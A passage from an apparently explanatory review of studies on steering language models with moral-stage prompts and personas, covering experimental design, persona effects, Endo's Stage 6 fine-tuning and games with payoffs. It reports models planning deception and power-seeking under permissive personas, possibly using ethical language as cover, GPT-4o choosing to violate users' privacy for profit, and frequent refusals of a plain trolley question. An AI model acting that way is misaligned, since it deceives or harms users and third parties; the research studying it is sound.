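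Even when all six prompts are equally long, differences in the length of the answers can affect the results. A Stage 5 prompt may lead a model to write 300 words before choosing an option, while a Stage 2 prompt leads it to write 50. The experimenter can set the same word limit for every condition, or ask for the option alone. If the advantage of Stage 5 disappears when the model can't write out its reasoning, the extra writing was probably the cause. The moral perspective might still have prompted that writing, but asking the model to think would be a simpler way to get it.

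The test is large enough to detect fairly small effects. At an accuracy of 80 percent on the 12,701 questions outside the moral subjects, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about one point between two conditions, and comparing the conditions question by question could detect even smaller differences. On the 100 questions in Business Ethics, two conditions could differ by ten points by chance. An experimenter who examines all 57 subjects will therefore find some where Stage 5 appears to help a great deal. A model that already answers nearly every question correctly can't gain much from a better prompt, so in a very strong model only the harm from a low-stage prompt may be visible.

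### Norwegian personas that moved some models

These experiments assume that a moral instruction can change a model's answers. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, tested this with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which Huang, Pi and Mougan had also used. Its questions cover five concerns: care and fairness, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity, which hold a group together. Each concern gets a score from 6 to 36. Andersen and Dichas gave the Norwegian version to six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and compared their scores with those of 1,282 Norwegians.

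They did not let the models write out an answer. For each question, they took the probability that the model would produce each digit from 1 to 6 and calculated the average:

score = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + … + 6 × p₆

A model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to 4 and 0.5 to 5 scores 4.5. A model that assigns similar probabilities on every question will get similar scores for all five concerns, whatever the questions are about.

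The questionnaire includes two control questions, one that an attentive person should score low and one they should score high. Among the Norwegians, 92.2 percent passed both. Three of the models did at least as well, and three failed. Without this check, the failures would have been easy to miss, because those models' flat answers happened to fall close to the Norwegian averages.

The researchers then added personas to the system prompt. One described a person who wants above all to protect the vulnerable and treat everyone fairly. Another described a person who values loyalty, tradition and respect for institutions. To measure the effect, the researchers averaged the scores for the three group concerns under each persona and subtracted one average from the other. They did the same for care and fairness, subtracting in the opposite order, and added the two differences. The highest possible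 total is 60.

| Model | Passed the attention check | Difference between the personas |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | Yes | 32.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Only with the scale in its usual order | 20.0 |
| NorMistral-11B-Thinking | No | about 11.5 |
| NorMistral-7B | No | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No | 0.4 |

The models whose answers depended on the questions shifted far in the intended direction, and two of the others hardly shifted. So a small effect from a stage prompt could mean that the model keeps its usual reasoning despite the prompt, or that its answers don't depend on the questions. The Defining Issues Test includes checks for careless answers, and researchers should apply them separately in each condition.

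A third persona described an adult Norwegian from a web panel who lives in a welfare state and has moderate moral views typical of the country. It did not mention any of the five concerns, yet it brought the three attentive models closer to the Norwegian average. The measure was the squared Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the model's five scores, μ is the Norwegian averages and Σ is the covariance of the Norwegians' scores. A difference from the average adds less to the distance if Norwegians often differ from one another in the same way. The squared distance fell from 3.65 to 2.05 for Gemma 4, from 6.26 to 2.37 for Qwen3-14B and from 11.59 to 2.69 for Qwen3-8B.

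Andersen and Dichas give these reductions as 44, 62 and 77 percent, but those figures are for squared distances, which exaggerate the change. The distances themselves fell by about 25, 38 and 52 percent. Reversing the order of the answer scale mattered as much as the persona did. Without a persona, Gemma 4's squared distance was 5.42 in one order and 2.80 in the other, a larger change than the persona made. Andersen and Dichas sensibly averaged the scores from both orders for the two models that could handle both. Researchers who test stage prompts with the options always in one order could easily mistake such an effect for a change of stage.

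With the scale reversed and no persona, Qwen3-8B had about a 30 percent probability of passing the attention check, close to the 25 percent expected from random answers. Adding the Norwegian persona raised it to about 98 percent. The persona seems to have made the model read the scale properly, so part of any change in its moral scores may come from better reading rather than different values.

The researchers also tried to steer the models by changing their internal numbers. They took the difference between a model's numbers for two contrasting sentences, such as one about loyalty and one about betrayal, and added it at the fifteenth layer while the model answered. In Gemma 4 this raised loyalty by 5.7 points, but it also raised authority by 8.4 and purity by 5.9. In the two Qwen3 models the five scores became almost equal. The method used only one pair of sentences and one layer, so a better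 version might work. Still, this result is a reason not to assume that the internal difference between a loyalty prompt and a betrayal prompt represents only loyalty.

### Personas that left harm and fairness in place

In *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and Cho (2026) found that much larger models changed their answers less. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the same questionnaire in English and another about values such as tradition and security. Every model answered each questionnaire as 200 random characters, such as a divorced Muslim farm manager born in Macao and living in Italy.

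On average, about 60 percent of the answers to a question fell on a single option, whoever the model was playing. Three separate sets of 200 characters gave nearly identical results, with correlations of about .99. Lee and colleagues call this persistence inertia and measure it with an index based on entropy, which is higher when answers are more spread out:

inertia = 1 − H / log₂ 6

H is the entropy of the answers across the six options. The index is 1 if all the answers fall on one option and 0 if they spread evenly over all six. An even split between two options gives .61. The researchers also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure steerability, meaning how far the distribution of answers with personas differed from the one without.

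| Concern | Inertia | Steerability | Answers on the two most common neighbouring options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | .50 | .29 | 91% |
| Harm | .46 | .29 | 89% |
| Loyalty to the group | .20 | .47 | 68% |
| Authority | .19 | .48 | 66% |
| Purity | .17 | .43 | 62% |

Harm and fairness were the hardest concerns to shift in all seven models. The researchers think this comes mainly from training that rewards harmless and fair answers and from the norms in the training text. The other three concerns were much easier to shift. On the second questionnaire, in three of the models, a character's religion had a very large effect on the importance of tradition, which averaged 2.48 for characters without a religion and 4.32 for Orthodox Christians. Religion had only a small effect on universalism, the value closest to harm and fairness. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the models may only have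 reproduced a stereotype of Orthodox Christians.

Their evidence that the order of the questions doesn't matter is weaker. With 60 characters and a random order, the weight the models gave to harm fell from 0.60 above their average rating to 0.14 above it, and fairness rose from below average to slightly above it. The researchers report a correlation of .77 between the two orders, but the five averages they print correlate at only about .49. The general preference for avoiding harm remained, but its size depended on how the questions were presented.

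Another, simpler explanation for much of the inertia is that the model may be playing its characters accurately when it gives them similar answers. For example, one question is whether hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person can do. Most people presumably think it is, whether they are farm managers in Italy or clerks in Peru. Without human answers from the same groups, we can't tell how much an accurate model's answers would vary.

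### Why the results differ

The contrast between the two persona experiments comes more from the instructions than from the models. The moral personas in the Norwegian study practically gave the models their answers, because they described someone who values loyalty and the questionnaire then measured loyalty. Lee's characters had an income, a marital status and a country, and the models had to infer the rest. The Norwegian web-panel persona was between the two, because it didn't mention the five concerns but explicitly requested moderate and typical views. A stage prompt is closer to the moral personas because it states what makes a choice right, so it should have a fair chance of changing how a capable model ranks moral considerations.

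The two sets of results may also agree more than they appear to. The Norwegian score adds the movement in care and fairness to the movement in loyalty, authority and purity. The last three can contribute up to 30 points, so the two Qwen3 models' scores of 20.0 and 21.9 could in principle have come entirely from these concerns, which Lee's models also changed easily. Researchers would need to report the two parts separately to find out whether care and fairness are hard to change even when a prompt addresses them directly.

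Chakraborty and colleagues measured accuracy, so their prompts succeeded when the models agreed more often with an answer key. A model can do that by reading the question better, without any change in its values. The values it expresses on a questionnaire can also change without its answers to other questions improving. MINT Research describes a comparison of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 in which each model was consistent within a single moral questionnaire. But the concerns the models endorsed there explained only 1 to 10 percent of the variation in their judgements of concrete cases, compared with 17 to 38 percent for people. If a model's general moral views have so little connection with its judgements about particular wrongs, there is less reason to expect them to affect its answers to chemistry questions.

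Models may also follow some outlooks more faithfully than others. MoReBench-Theory, a set of 150 cases from Scale Labs, tests whether a model can reason under five major ethical frameworks. According to MINT Research, models did better with utilitarian and duty-based reasoning than with the rest. A similar test for Kohlberg's stages would check each prompt separately, since a model that can follow Stage 4 may not be able to follow Stage 2.

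Lee's results suggest that a Stage 2 prompt may be harder for a model to follow than a Stage 4 prompt. Stage 4 prompts emphasise duty and institutions, which are close to the concerns that moved easily. Under a Stage 2 prompt, the model should count other people's suffering only where it affects the person deciding, and harm was one of the concerns that moved least. If asked whether Helen should report Derek, a model with a Stage 2 prompt might correctly weigh her job against his favours, but then add that she should also think of the colleagues who gave up their hours. A scorer who read only the first half would count the prompt as a success.

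## Studies of whether stage reasoning carries over to action

A model, like a person, may give good Stage 4 reasons for keeping a promise and still break it when there is something to gain. Nisan and Koriat (1989) point out that Kohlberg's method assigns a stage based only on how a person justifies a choice, so the theory needs a separate account of how reasoning leads to one choice rather than another. They consider the simple hypothesis that people compare the arguments they can find for each option and choose the side with the better ones. If that is right, a stage prompt will change a model's choices only where it makes one side's arguments stronger.

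### Blasi's review

The psychologist Augusto Blasi reviewed the early evidence on people in *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980), which covers delinquency, honesty, altruism and conformity. Blasi contrasted the view that needs and impulses drive what people do, with little role for reasoning, with Kohlberg's view that moral behaviour is essentially rational. The studies mostly favoured Kohlberg's view, but Blasi thought this support needed qualifying in every area. For example, only 10 of 15 selected studies of delinquency found lower stages among young offenders.

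Snarey and Samuelson also conclude that reasoning and behaviour are related. For instance, people at higher stages are more likely to help a stranger who needs medical attention. But Snarey and Samuelson add that many other factors affect the relationship, so a person's stage only weakly predicts what they will do on a particular day.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Kohlberg held that mature reasoning is necessary for mature moral action but not sufficient for it. For example, a person must understand why an agreement binds both sides in order to keep it for that reason, but may still give in to the temptation to break it.

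In his 1971 lecture, Kohlberg described a study in which 100 sixth-graders had a chance to cheat on tests. Seventy-five percent of those at Stages 1 to 4 cheated, compared with 20 percent of those at Stages 5 and 6. In another study, of college students, the figures were 42 and 11 percent. The result for the children is doubtful, because under the later scoring manual Stage 5 did not appear before people's early twenties. The children who resisted cheating may well have reasoned differently from the others, but probably not at Stage 5.

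One study looked at Berkeley students deciding whether to join a sit-in for freedom of political communication. About 80 percent of those at Stage 6 took part, compared with 50 percent at Stage 5 and only 10 percent at Stages 3 and 4. But about 60 percent of those at Stage 2 also joined. Kohlberg answered that a protest is neither virtuous nor vicious in itself, and that only the understanding behind it makes it virtuous. This makes reasoning necessary for moral action by definition, so data on behaviour cannot test the claim. For predicting behaviour, the Stage 2 result matters more than this definition, because those students joined at a rate closer to that of Stages 5 and 6 than to that of Stages 3 and 4.

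Kohlberg's account of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment changed over time. Milgram's experimenter ordered participants to give someone increasingly strong electric shocks, though the victim was an actor who received none. In 1971 Kohlberg reported that 75 percent of the participants at Stage 6 refused or stopped, compared with 13 percent of the rest. He later explained the behaviour by moral type, which can differ between people at the same stage. Type A people rely on authority and see rules as fixed, while Type B people treat others as ends in themselves and do not rely on authority. Snarey and Samuelson give results for 26 of the student participants. Of those with Type B reasoning, 86 percent quit, whatever their stage, compared with 18 percent of those with an ambiguous type and none of those with Type A.

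With so few students, 86 percent may mean six people out of seven. It is also unsurprising that people who don't rely on authority when discussing dilemmas were more willing to disobey an experimenter. Still, scorers assign moral types mainly from the content of an answer, which stage scoring tries to leave out. A prompt that describes only a stage's structure may therefore omit something that matters for behaviour.

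Kohlberg concluded that before moral reasoning leads to action, a person has to decide what is right in the situation and then accept responsibility for doing it. Other psychologists have tried to link reasoning to action through moral identity or moral emotions. *Phronesis and the Knowledge-Action Gap in Moral Psychology and Moral Education* reviews both proposals and considers an alternative, Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, which has several components. It is unclear what would correspond to any of these in a language model. But a stage prompt that only describes how to judge what is right doesn't specify how much weight the model should give that judgement relative to its other instructions.

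### Training models towards Stage 6

In *Vertical Moral Growth for Robust Alignment*, Endo trained models from three families to give Stage 6 answers and then tested whether they were less likely to deceive. Endo presented the work at a workshop in Singapore in January 2026.

GPT-4o wrote 50 dilemmas in Japanese, on subjects from environmental justice to AI governance, and an expert on human development checked them. GPT-4o also wrote the Stage 6 resolutions, which experts approved. Each dilemma therefore had a Stage 6 answer to compare with the ordinary answer a model gave before training.

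The first training step, supervised fine-tuning, uses only the Stage 6 answers and makes the model more likely to write such an answer when given the dilemma. The second step, direct preference optimization, pairs each Stage 6 answer with the model's own earlier answer and makes the Stage 6 answer more likely relative to the earlier one. Suppose a model first advised an employee to follow company procedure because firms depend on it. The first step would train it to write about the dignity of the people the company was harming, and the second would also steer it away from the argument about procedure.

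Neither step separates the structure of an answer from its wording, so if the preferred answers mention dignity more often, a model can satisfy much of the training objective by doing the same.

### How Endo scored stage and deception

Endo measured stage by giving the models 20 new dilemmas. Two reviewers trained in Kohlberg's scoring rated each answer from 1 to 6. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But Kohlberg's final manual has no criteria for Stage 6, so the reviewers had to use others. Two reviewers can also agree closely when their criteria mainly detect vocabulary rather than reasoning.

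To test for deception, Endo wrote 40 prompts that gave the model a persona with explicit permission to deceive to protect itself or gain power. One asked for a plan to "eliminate human interference". Two reviewers counted an answer as deceptive if it complied by planning deception or manipulation, and as non-deceptive if it refused or turned the request towards something ethical. Endo did not measure how often the reviewers agreed.

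The test measures whether a model will help a user with a dishonest plan when its instructions allow it. This is narrower than "deception" suggests, because a model that openly writes a dishonest plan at the user's request has not deceived that user. Writing such a plan is closer to action than writing a moral essay, but it is still only text.

| Model | Average stage, before and after | Deceptive answers, before and after |
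|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in Japanese | 4.7 → 6.0 | 62.5% → 12.5% |
| GPT-4o, in English | 4.9 → 6.0 | 45% → 22.5% |
| Llama3-70B | 5.1 → 5.6 | 87.5% after training |
| Llama3-3B | 5.0 → 5.8 | 75% after training |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.8 → 5.7 | 22.5% → 37.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.5 → 5.8 | 40% → 50% |

The stage of the stated reasoning rose in every model. The smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, ended at a higher stage than Llama3-70B, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters. The small model seems more likely to have learned how Stage 6 answers sound than to have become the better reasoner about justice.

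Endo's headline result, an 80 percent fall in deception in GPT-4o, applies only to Japanese, the language of the training dilemmas, where deceptive answers fell from 25 to 5 out of 40. In English they halved, from 18 to 9. By Fisher's exact test, which Endo used for the Japanese result, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the English one about 6 percent of the time. The Japanese result is strong evidence that the training changed how GPT-4o responded to these prompts, but the evidence that the change carried over to English is weaker.

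The Llama3 models are the study's clearest case of a higher stage score without better conduct. They wrote about universal principles when given a dilemma but still planned deception when the persona allowed it.

Endo finds the Qwen3 models the most alarming, arguing that they learned to use ethical language to justify bad behaviour. The evidence is thin. The increase for Qwen3-32B was six answers out of 40 and was not statistically significant. In Endo's example, the model is asked for a plan to maximise power and influence, and it proposes to build on universal ethical principles and promote ethical AI by working with humans. This could be a cover for seeking power, as Endo believes, or an attempt to turn a bad request into a harmless one, which the scoring rules would count as non-deceptive. Reviewers could read such answers either way, so the missing measure of agreement matters.

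### Why the training worked in one family

Endo's main explanation is the depth of the training. Endo trained Llama3 and Qwen3 with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. For GPT-4o, Endo used OpenAI's fine-tuning service and infers that it adjusts the whole model. Shallow training might change a model's style without changing its behaviour much.

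That is plausible, but GPT-4o differed from the other models in more than the training method. It had also written the Stage 6 answers it was trained on. Llama3 and Qwen3 also had different results from each other, even though both were trained with low-rank adaptation. Endo tentatively attributes this to differences in how models respond to such training. The obvious next experiment would be to train every model with the same method.

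The study also needs a comparison with another stage, such as a copy of GPT-4o trained on equally careful Stage 4 answers to the same dilemmas. If that copy's deception rate fell just as far, the cause would be training on thoughtful ethical prose in general rather than Stage 6 reasoning. Endo also found the trained models more helpful on 15 everyday questions. GPT-4o's advice on removing a blood stain, for example, now included a warning about chlorine bleach. Endo judged helpfulness by reading and comparing the answers, which is weaker evidence than the MMLU results under stage prompts.

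### Moral contexts in games with payoffs

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, tested what models do when the moral choice costs them something. Their framework, MoralSim, has models play two repeated games. One is the prisoner's dilemma. In the other, the public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a shared pool, and player *i* receives:

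payoff = E − cᵢ + a × (total contributions) / N

E is the player's starting amount, cᵢ is the player's contribution, N is the number of players and a is a multiplier between 1 and N. With two players and a multiplier of 1.5, if one player contributes 10 units, each player receives 7.5. The pair gains 5 units, but the contributor loses 2.5.

The researchers ran each game in a neutral version and in three moral contexts. In one, two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In another, rival AI companies choose whether to respect their users' privacy, and in the third, competing manufacturers choose whether to make a household cleaner in a way that harms the environment. The opponent either always cooperated or always defected. In some games, a model was eliminated if its payoff fell too low.

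These are the average rates of cooperation, which the researchers call the morality score:

| Model | Neutral version | Moral contexts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
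| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

The moral context raised cooperation in all nine models, by an average of about 25 points. But six of the nine still cooperated less than half the time, and a seventh, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only slightly more than half. In one privacy game, GPT-4o decided to use data that violated users' privacy because this could bring higher profits. All the models cooperated less when they risked elimination. Most models cooperated most often with a business partner and least often when the victims were users of a rival's product or their own product, who had no part in the game.

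A middling score is hard to interpret because half the opponents defected every time. A model that copied its opponent's last move would score about 50 percent, and many people would call that strategy fair. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have partly done this, since it matched its opponent's previous move more often than any other model did. But reciprocity can't explain the lowest scores, because DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B also defected against most opponents who cooperated.

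In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, DeepSeek R1 and the largest Qwen3 model showed the least moral decoupling, but they cooperated least in this study's games, where choices had payoffs. A model can therefore make choices that match its reasons when writing about the Heinz dilemma and still favor its own payoff in a game. The two studies may have used different versions of the models, but a high stage score on famous dilemmas evidently does not guarantee cooperation.

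MoralSim described a contract or an environmental risk to the models without telling them to be moral or how much weight to give the contract or risk. A stage prompt is more direct, so it might have a larger effect on how the models play.

### Agents with an assigned morality

Direct instructions did control behaviour in a simulated society. In *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) placed eight agents controlled by a language model in a prehistoric world where they could gather plants, hunt, share food, have children, rob and fight. They assigned each agent one of four moral types, based on the philosopher Peter Singer's idea of an expanding circle of concern rather than on Kohlberg's stages. Selfish agents care only about themselves, and kin-focused agents help only their family. Reciprocal agents help those who treat others in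 the same way, while universal agents help everybody and harm nobody, even when others exploit them.

The researchers tested whether the agents behaved according to their assigned types by having GPT-5 infer each agent's type from its behaviour. It was right 89 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Accuracy fell to 84 percent when the researchers removed a step for checking whether a plan was faithful to the assigned type, and to 67 percent when they used a much simpler agent design. Rewording the prompts made almost no difference.

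Zhou and colleagues say that the individual agents' behaviour comes from following instructions, so they focus on which types of agent survive, which the prompts don't determine. This distinction is sensible, because it would be circular to tell an agent to help everyone and then present its generosity as a discovery about moral reasoning. Selfish agents rarely survived, partly because they attacked one another when food was scarce.

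The difference from MoralSim probably comes from how fully the prompt specifies what to do. "Help only your family" already specifies the choice, whereas a contract in the background gives the model only one reason among several. A stage prompt falls between the two because it specifies which reasons count but, if it is a good one, leaves the choice open. There is therefore less reason to expect it to control behaviour as firmly as an assigned type does.

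### Measuring choices under a stage prompt

A stage prompt can change the reasons a model writes without changing its choices, so experimenters have to measure those choices separately to learn whether the prompt affects action. In Endo's Llama3 models, for example, stated reasoning improved while answers to the adversarial prompts stayed mostly deceptive.

People at Stage 4 can defend either side of a dilemma, so the experimenter can't just count how many models choose the "Stage 4 action". But the stages do differ in which facts should affect a choice. In the warehouse dilemma, the experimenter could remove the favours that Derek does for Helen. This should make the model more willing to report him under the Stage 2 prompt, but matter much less under the Stage 4 prompt. Removing the company's promise of confidentiality should matter more under Stage 4, because it changes Helen's duties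 as a representative.

Each version should start a new conversation and ask only for the choice, so that the model doesn't first write an argument and then choose whatever fits it. The experimenter can collect the reasons in a separate run. To test choices that require some personal sacrifice, the same prompts and the matched neutral control could be used in a game like MoralSim's. A Stage 2 agent should cooperate while its partner returns the favour and stop when cooperation no longer benefits it. If agents under the Stage 2 and Stage 5 prompts play identically against every opponent, the prompts have changed only how the agents explain their choices.

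## Checking that a stage prompt did what it claims

A change in a model's choices or exam results under a Stage 4 prompt is evidence about Stage 4 only if the prompt produced Stage 4 reasoning. Experimenters therefore need a manipulation check, a separate measurement of whether the prompt had its intended effect. For example, a psychologist who shows people a sad film before a memory test might ask them how sad they feel. The check is harder with a language model, which may give the expected answers because it matched words in the prompt, memorized textbook material or tends to pick the first option in a list.

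There is little established practice to follow. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers on the moral competence of language models, only 13 of which tested how far a model's moral outlook can change on request.

### When the prompt gives away the answers

The Defining Issues Test is the most convenient check, and Kim, Hong and Kim used it before their exam. One consideration in its famine story is whether to uphold the community's laws. If a Stage 4 prompt tells a model that right choices "uphold the law", the model can rank that consideration first just by matching the words. Its maintaining norms score will then rise whether or not it can explain why laws matter, so the check is circular because the experimenter supplied the matching words in the prompt.

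Avoiding shared words helps, but models can usually identify what a question measures. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models four published questionnaires on personality, values, moral concerns and "dark" traits such as narcissism. The models averaged 0.94 out of 1 at identifying which trait each item measured, while guessing among five traits would score 0.2. The researchers also gave the models a target score for each item and told them to pick the answer that would produce it. GPT-5 missed the target by an average of 0.10 points, whereas random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73.

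*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) argues that questionnaires written for people have a general weakness when given to models, which is that the model can infer what is being measured. The Defining Issues Test was not among the four questionnaires it studied, but a stage description in the prompt works much like a target score, because it lets the model infer which considerations the experimenter hopes it will rank highest.

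One remedy is to add decoys, considerations that repeat the prompt's words but belong to another stage. The Stage 4 prompt for the warehouse dilemma mentions duties and roles, so a decoy could be the Stage 2 concern "Would doing her duty improve Helen's chances of promotion?" The list should also include a Stage 4 concern that shares no important words with the prompt, such as "Would anyone believe the timesheets after this?" A model that only matches words will favor the decoy, and one that follows the description should favor the Stage 4 concern.

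Even with decoys, the ranking test works best as a supplement to a main check in which the model gives reasons in its own words.

### Dilemmas the model has already read

Under a Stage 4 prompt, a model might reproduce a textbook's sample answer to the Heinz dilemma without being able to reason the same way about anything else. The Defining Issues Test carries a similar risk because its stories are published. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers and found that 66 used fixed test cases, which later models may have been trained on.

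Han and colleagues tried to measure this kind of memory. They hid the most important word of each questionnaire item and had the models fill it in. The average model succeeded 39 percent of the time and GPT-5 succeeded 79 percent of the time. The models did worse when they had to write an item from only its number and the questionnaire's name. The average similarity between their text and the real item was 0.31, about the same as the 0.32 for a plain definition of the trait. GPT-5 reached 0.56.

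Most of these models therefore seem able to identify what the questionnaires measure but not to recite them. Identifying what an item measures may not require memory, since anyone can guess that "is reserved" concerns sociability. The researchers count both recall and inference as contamination, but the two need different remedies, because new items prevent recall without preventing inference.

In the earlier survey by Tanmay and colleagues, GPT-4 got almost the same P score on old and new dilemmas, so memorisation may not matter much when the prompt doesn't name a stage. Naming a stage makes a memorised answer easier to use because it specifies which answer is wanted. An experimenter can test for this by including the Heinz dilemma alongside new ones. If the Stage 4 prompt produces Stage 4 reasons far more often for Heinz than for the others, the model is probably reciting memorised answers.

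A model can easily recognise the Heinz story even if Heinz has a new name and the drug is different. But a completely new dilemma may not bring out differences between stages. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) note in their review of the field, *Large language model psychometrics*, that researchers rarely check whether newly written items cover what they are supposed to measure. To check a new dilemma, two people trained in Kohlberg's scoring could each try to write an answer at every stage for both choices, and discard the dilemma if they can't. The experimenter should also keep the dilemmas offline until the experiment is over.

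### Labels, order and wording

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined a study that had given models self-driving car dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine experiment. Each question described two outcomes, "Case 1" and "Case 2", and the model had to choose one. When Oh and Demberg changed only the labels, to "(A)" and "(B)", the apparent preferences of a small model, Llama 2 7B, almost completely reversed. The model had leaned slightly towards Case 1, but with the new labels it chose (B) nearly every time it gave a valid answer.

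The original study's design made such habits look like values. Outcomes that spared older people appeared as Case 1 about three times as often as outcomes that spared younger people, so a model that tended to choose Case 1 seemed to favor older people.

Oh and Demberg then balanced the questions and gave four models each question in 16 formats, which differed in details such as labels, order and punctuation. The most stable model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer in all 16 formats only 12.61 percent of the time. The figure is this low partly because 15 changes to the format give a model 15 chances to change its answer. A typical change altered about a sixth of the answers when the options were still called cases, and about a quarter when they had letters. Some answers would probably have changed even without a new format, because the models generated text partly at random.

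The same model was almost always right when one option killed pedestrians and the other spared everyone, so it could follow the format. Oh and Demberg's conclusion that the models cannot reason about moral dilemmas goes further than the evidence, because a model may also switch between two options for trivial reasons when it rates them nearly equal. But a list of twelve considerations is likely to contain many near ties too, so a format effect could easily be mistaken for a small effect of the prompt.

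In a ranking test, the experimenter can correct for any preference for a position by rotating the list. Twelve rotations put every consideration in every position once, so averaging across them cancels out the preference. The experimenter should also include a few questions with obvious answers to check whether the model can handle the format under each prompt.

Rewording a question can affect a model's answers even more than relabelling the options. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering was more willing to pull the lever than GPT-4o, which has no such training. They concluded that reasoning makes models more utilitarian. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), Himmelreich repeated the study that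 March with four OpenAI models and several wordings.

The original prompt named the trolley problem without describing it and then continued, "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o answered yes 14 percent of the time. When Himmelreich described the situation instead of naming it, GPT-4o answered yes every time. When the question was whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, it answered yes 99 percent of the time. With both wordings, the difference between reasoning models and other models practically disappeared. GPT-4o had seldom answered no to the original question. It refused or gave no clear answer in 69 percent of cases, so the apparent moral objection was mostly a tendency to avoid giving advice.

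Himmelreich treats the three wordings as equivalent, which is doubtful for the one about permissibility, because an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. In the footbridge version of the problem, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge. GPT-4o-mini approved of pushing him at most 7 percent of the time under the other wordings, but 92 percent of the time when asked whether it was permissible. The prompt that describes the trolley problem is better evidence of fragility, since it only spells out the facts. Part of the original finding also held. When Himmelreich described the footbridge case, the two reasoning models chose to push 43 and 71 percent of the time, and GPT-4o never did.

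The share of yes answers about the lever also fell from 30 to 14 percent in nine days with the same version of GPT-4o and the same prompt, perhaps because OpenAI had changed its safety filters. An experimenter who tests the Stage 2 prompt one week and the Stage 5 prompt the next could mistake such a change for an effect of the stage. Running all the conditions on the same day, in random order, avoids this.

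Refusals need their own column in the results. A Stage 2 prompt may make a model refuse more often. If the experimenter drops the refusals, only the answers in which the model cooperated are left, and the prompt seems more successful than it was.

The models in both studies are much less capable than the best current ones, which may be less sensitive to format, so such tests are worth repeating on newer models.

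### Judges that reward vocabulary

Free-text answers avoid the problems of a ranked list, but they have to be scored. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, model judges assigned the stages, and the best predictors of a postconventional score were the writing's semantic density (a correlation of .61) and syntactic complexity (.55). Together with the paper's other language measures, these explained 68 percent of the variation in average stage, while model size explained 27 percent.

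This does not prove that the judges were biased. A Stage 5 argument has to connect a rule, the people who agreed to it and the people it fails, which usually takes longer sentences than saying that Heinz will go to jail. To separate the argument from the writing, an experimenter can write each argument in two styles and see whether the score changes. These examples, invented for the warehouse dilemma, all support keeping Derek's secret:

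| Argument | Plain words | Lofty words |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 2 | Derek covers her shifts, so she'd lose out if the company sacked him. | The reciprocity between them confers benefits on Helen that his dismissal would extinguish. |
| Stage 5 | Nobody should lose a job before they've had their say, including people Helen can't stand. | Procedural justice entails a universal entitlement to a hearing prior to any deprivation of livelihood. |

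A good judge assigns the same stage to both versions of an argument. If a judge rates the lofty Stage 2 version as Stage 5, the experimenter can't use that judge to score stage prompts, because a Stage 5 prompt could appear to work just by making the model's language more formal.

The three judges in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* gave similar scores on average, but this is weak evidence that they were accurate or even that they agreed. Two judges can have the same average and still disagree about many individual answers. A judge that scored nearly every fluent answer as stage 5 or 6 would also make the stages vary little from one dilemma to another, although the researchers argue that generous judges could not explain this lack of variation.

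The judges were also less confident about the few answers they placed at Stages 3 and 4 (average confidence 0.71) than about those at Stages 5 and 6 (0.87). This is a drawback for an experiment with stage prompts, since half or more of the conditions are meant to produce lower stages. The researchers found it reassuring because most of their answers were at the higher stages, but they still recommend checking the scores against human ones.

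### Simulated people and real ones

*Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs* (Xiao, Noh and Gonzalez-Franco, May 2026) compared model judges with human raters on both simulated and real people. It used psychologist Robert Kegan's theory instead of Kohlberg's. Kegan's five stages describe how people make sense of their experience. At Stage 3, other people's expectations shape a person's identity, and at Stage 4 the person judges those expectations by their own values. The researchers wrote a test with 20 unfinished sentences, such as "When a promise is broken...", and scored the completed set as a whole. Scorers could use half-stages for people between stages.

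The simulated people were based on 23 descriptions of individuals at known stages from the psychological literature. Gemini 3.1 Pro played each person six times, which gave 138 completed tests. Twelve models then tried to identify the intended stage. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro itself were right in all 138 cases.

The researchers next gave the test to 83 people. Three human raters scored their answers independently, and the researchers used the majority's stage, or the middle one if all three disagreed. The models' ratings matched this human score exactly in 46.3 percent of cases and came within half a stage in 82.9 percent. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was only 0.49.

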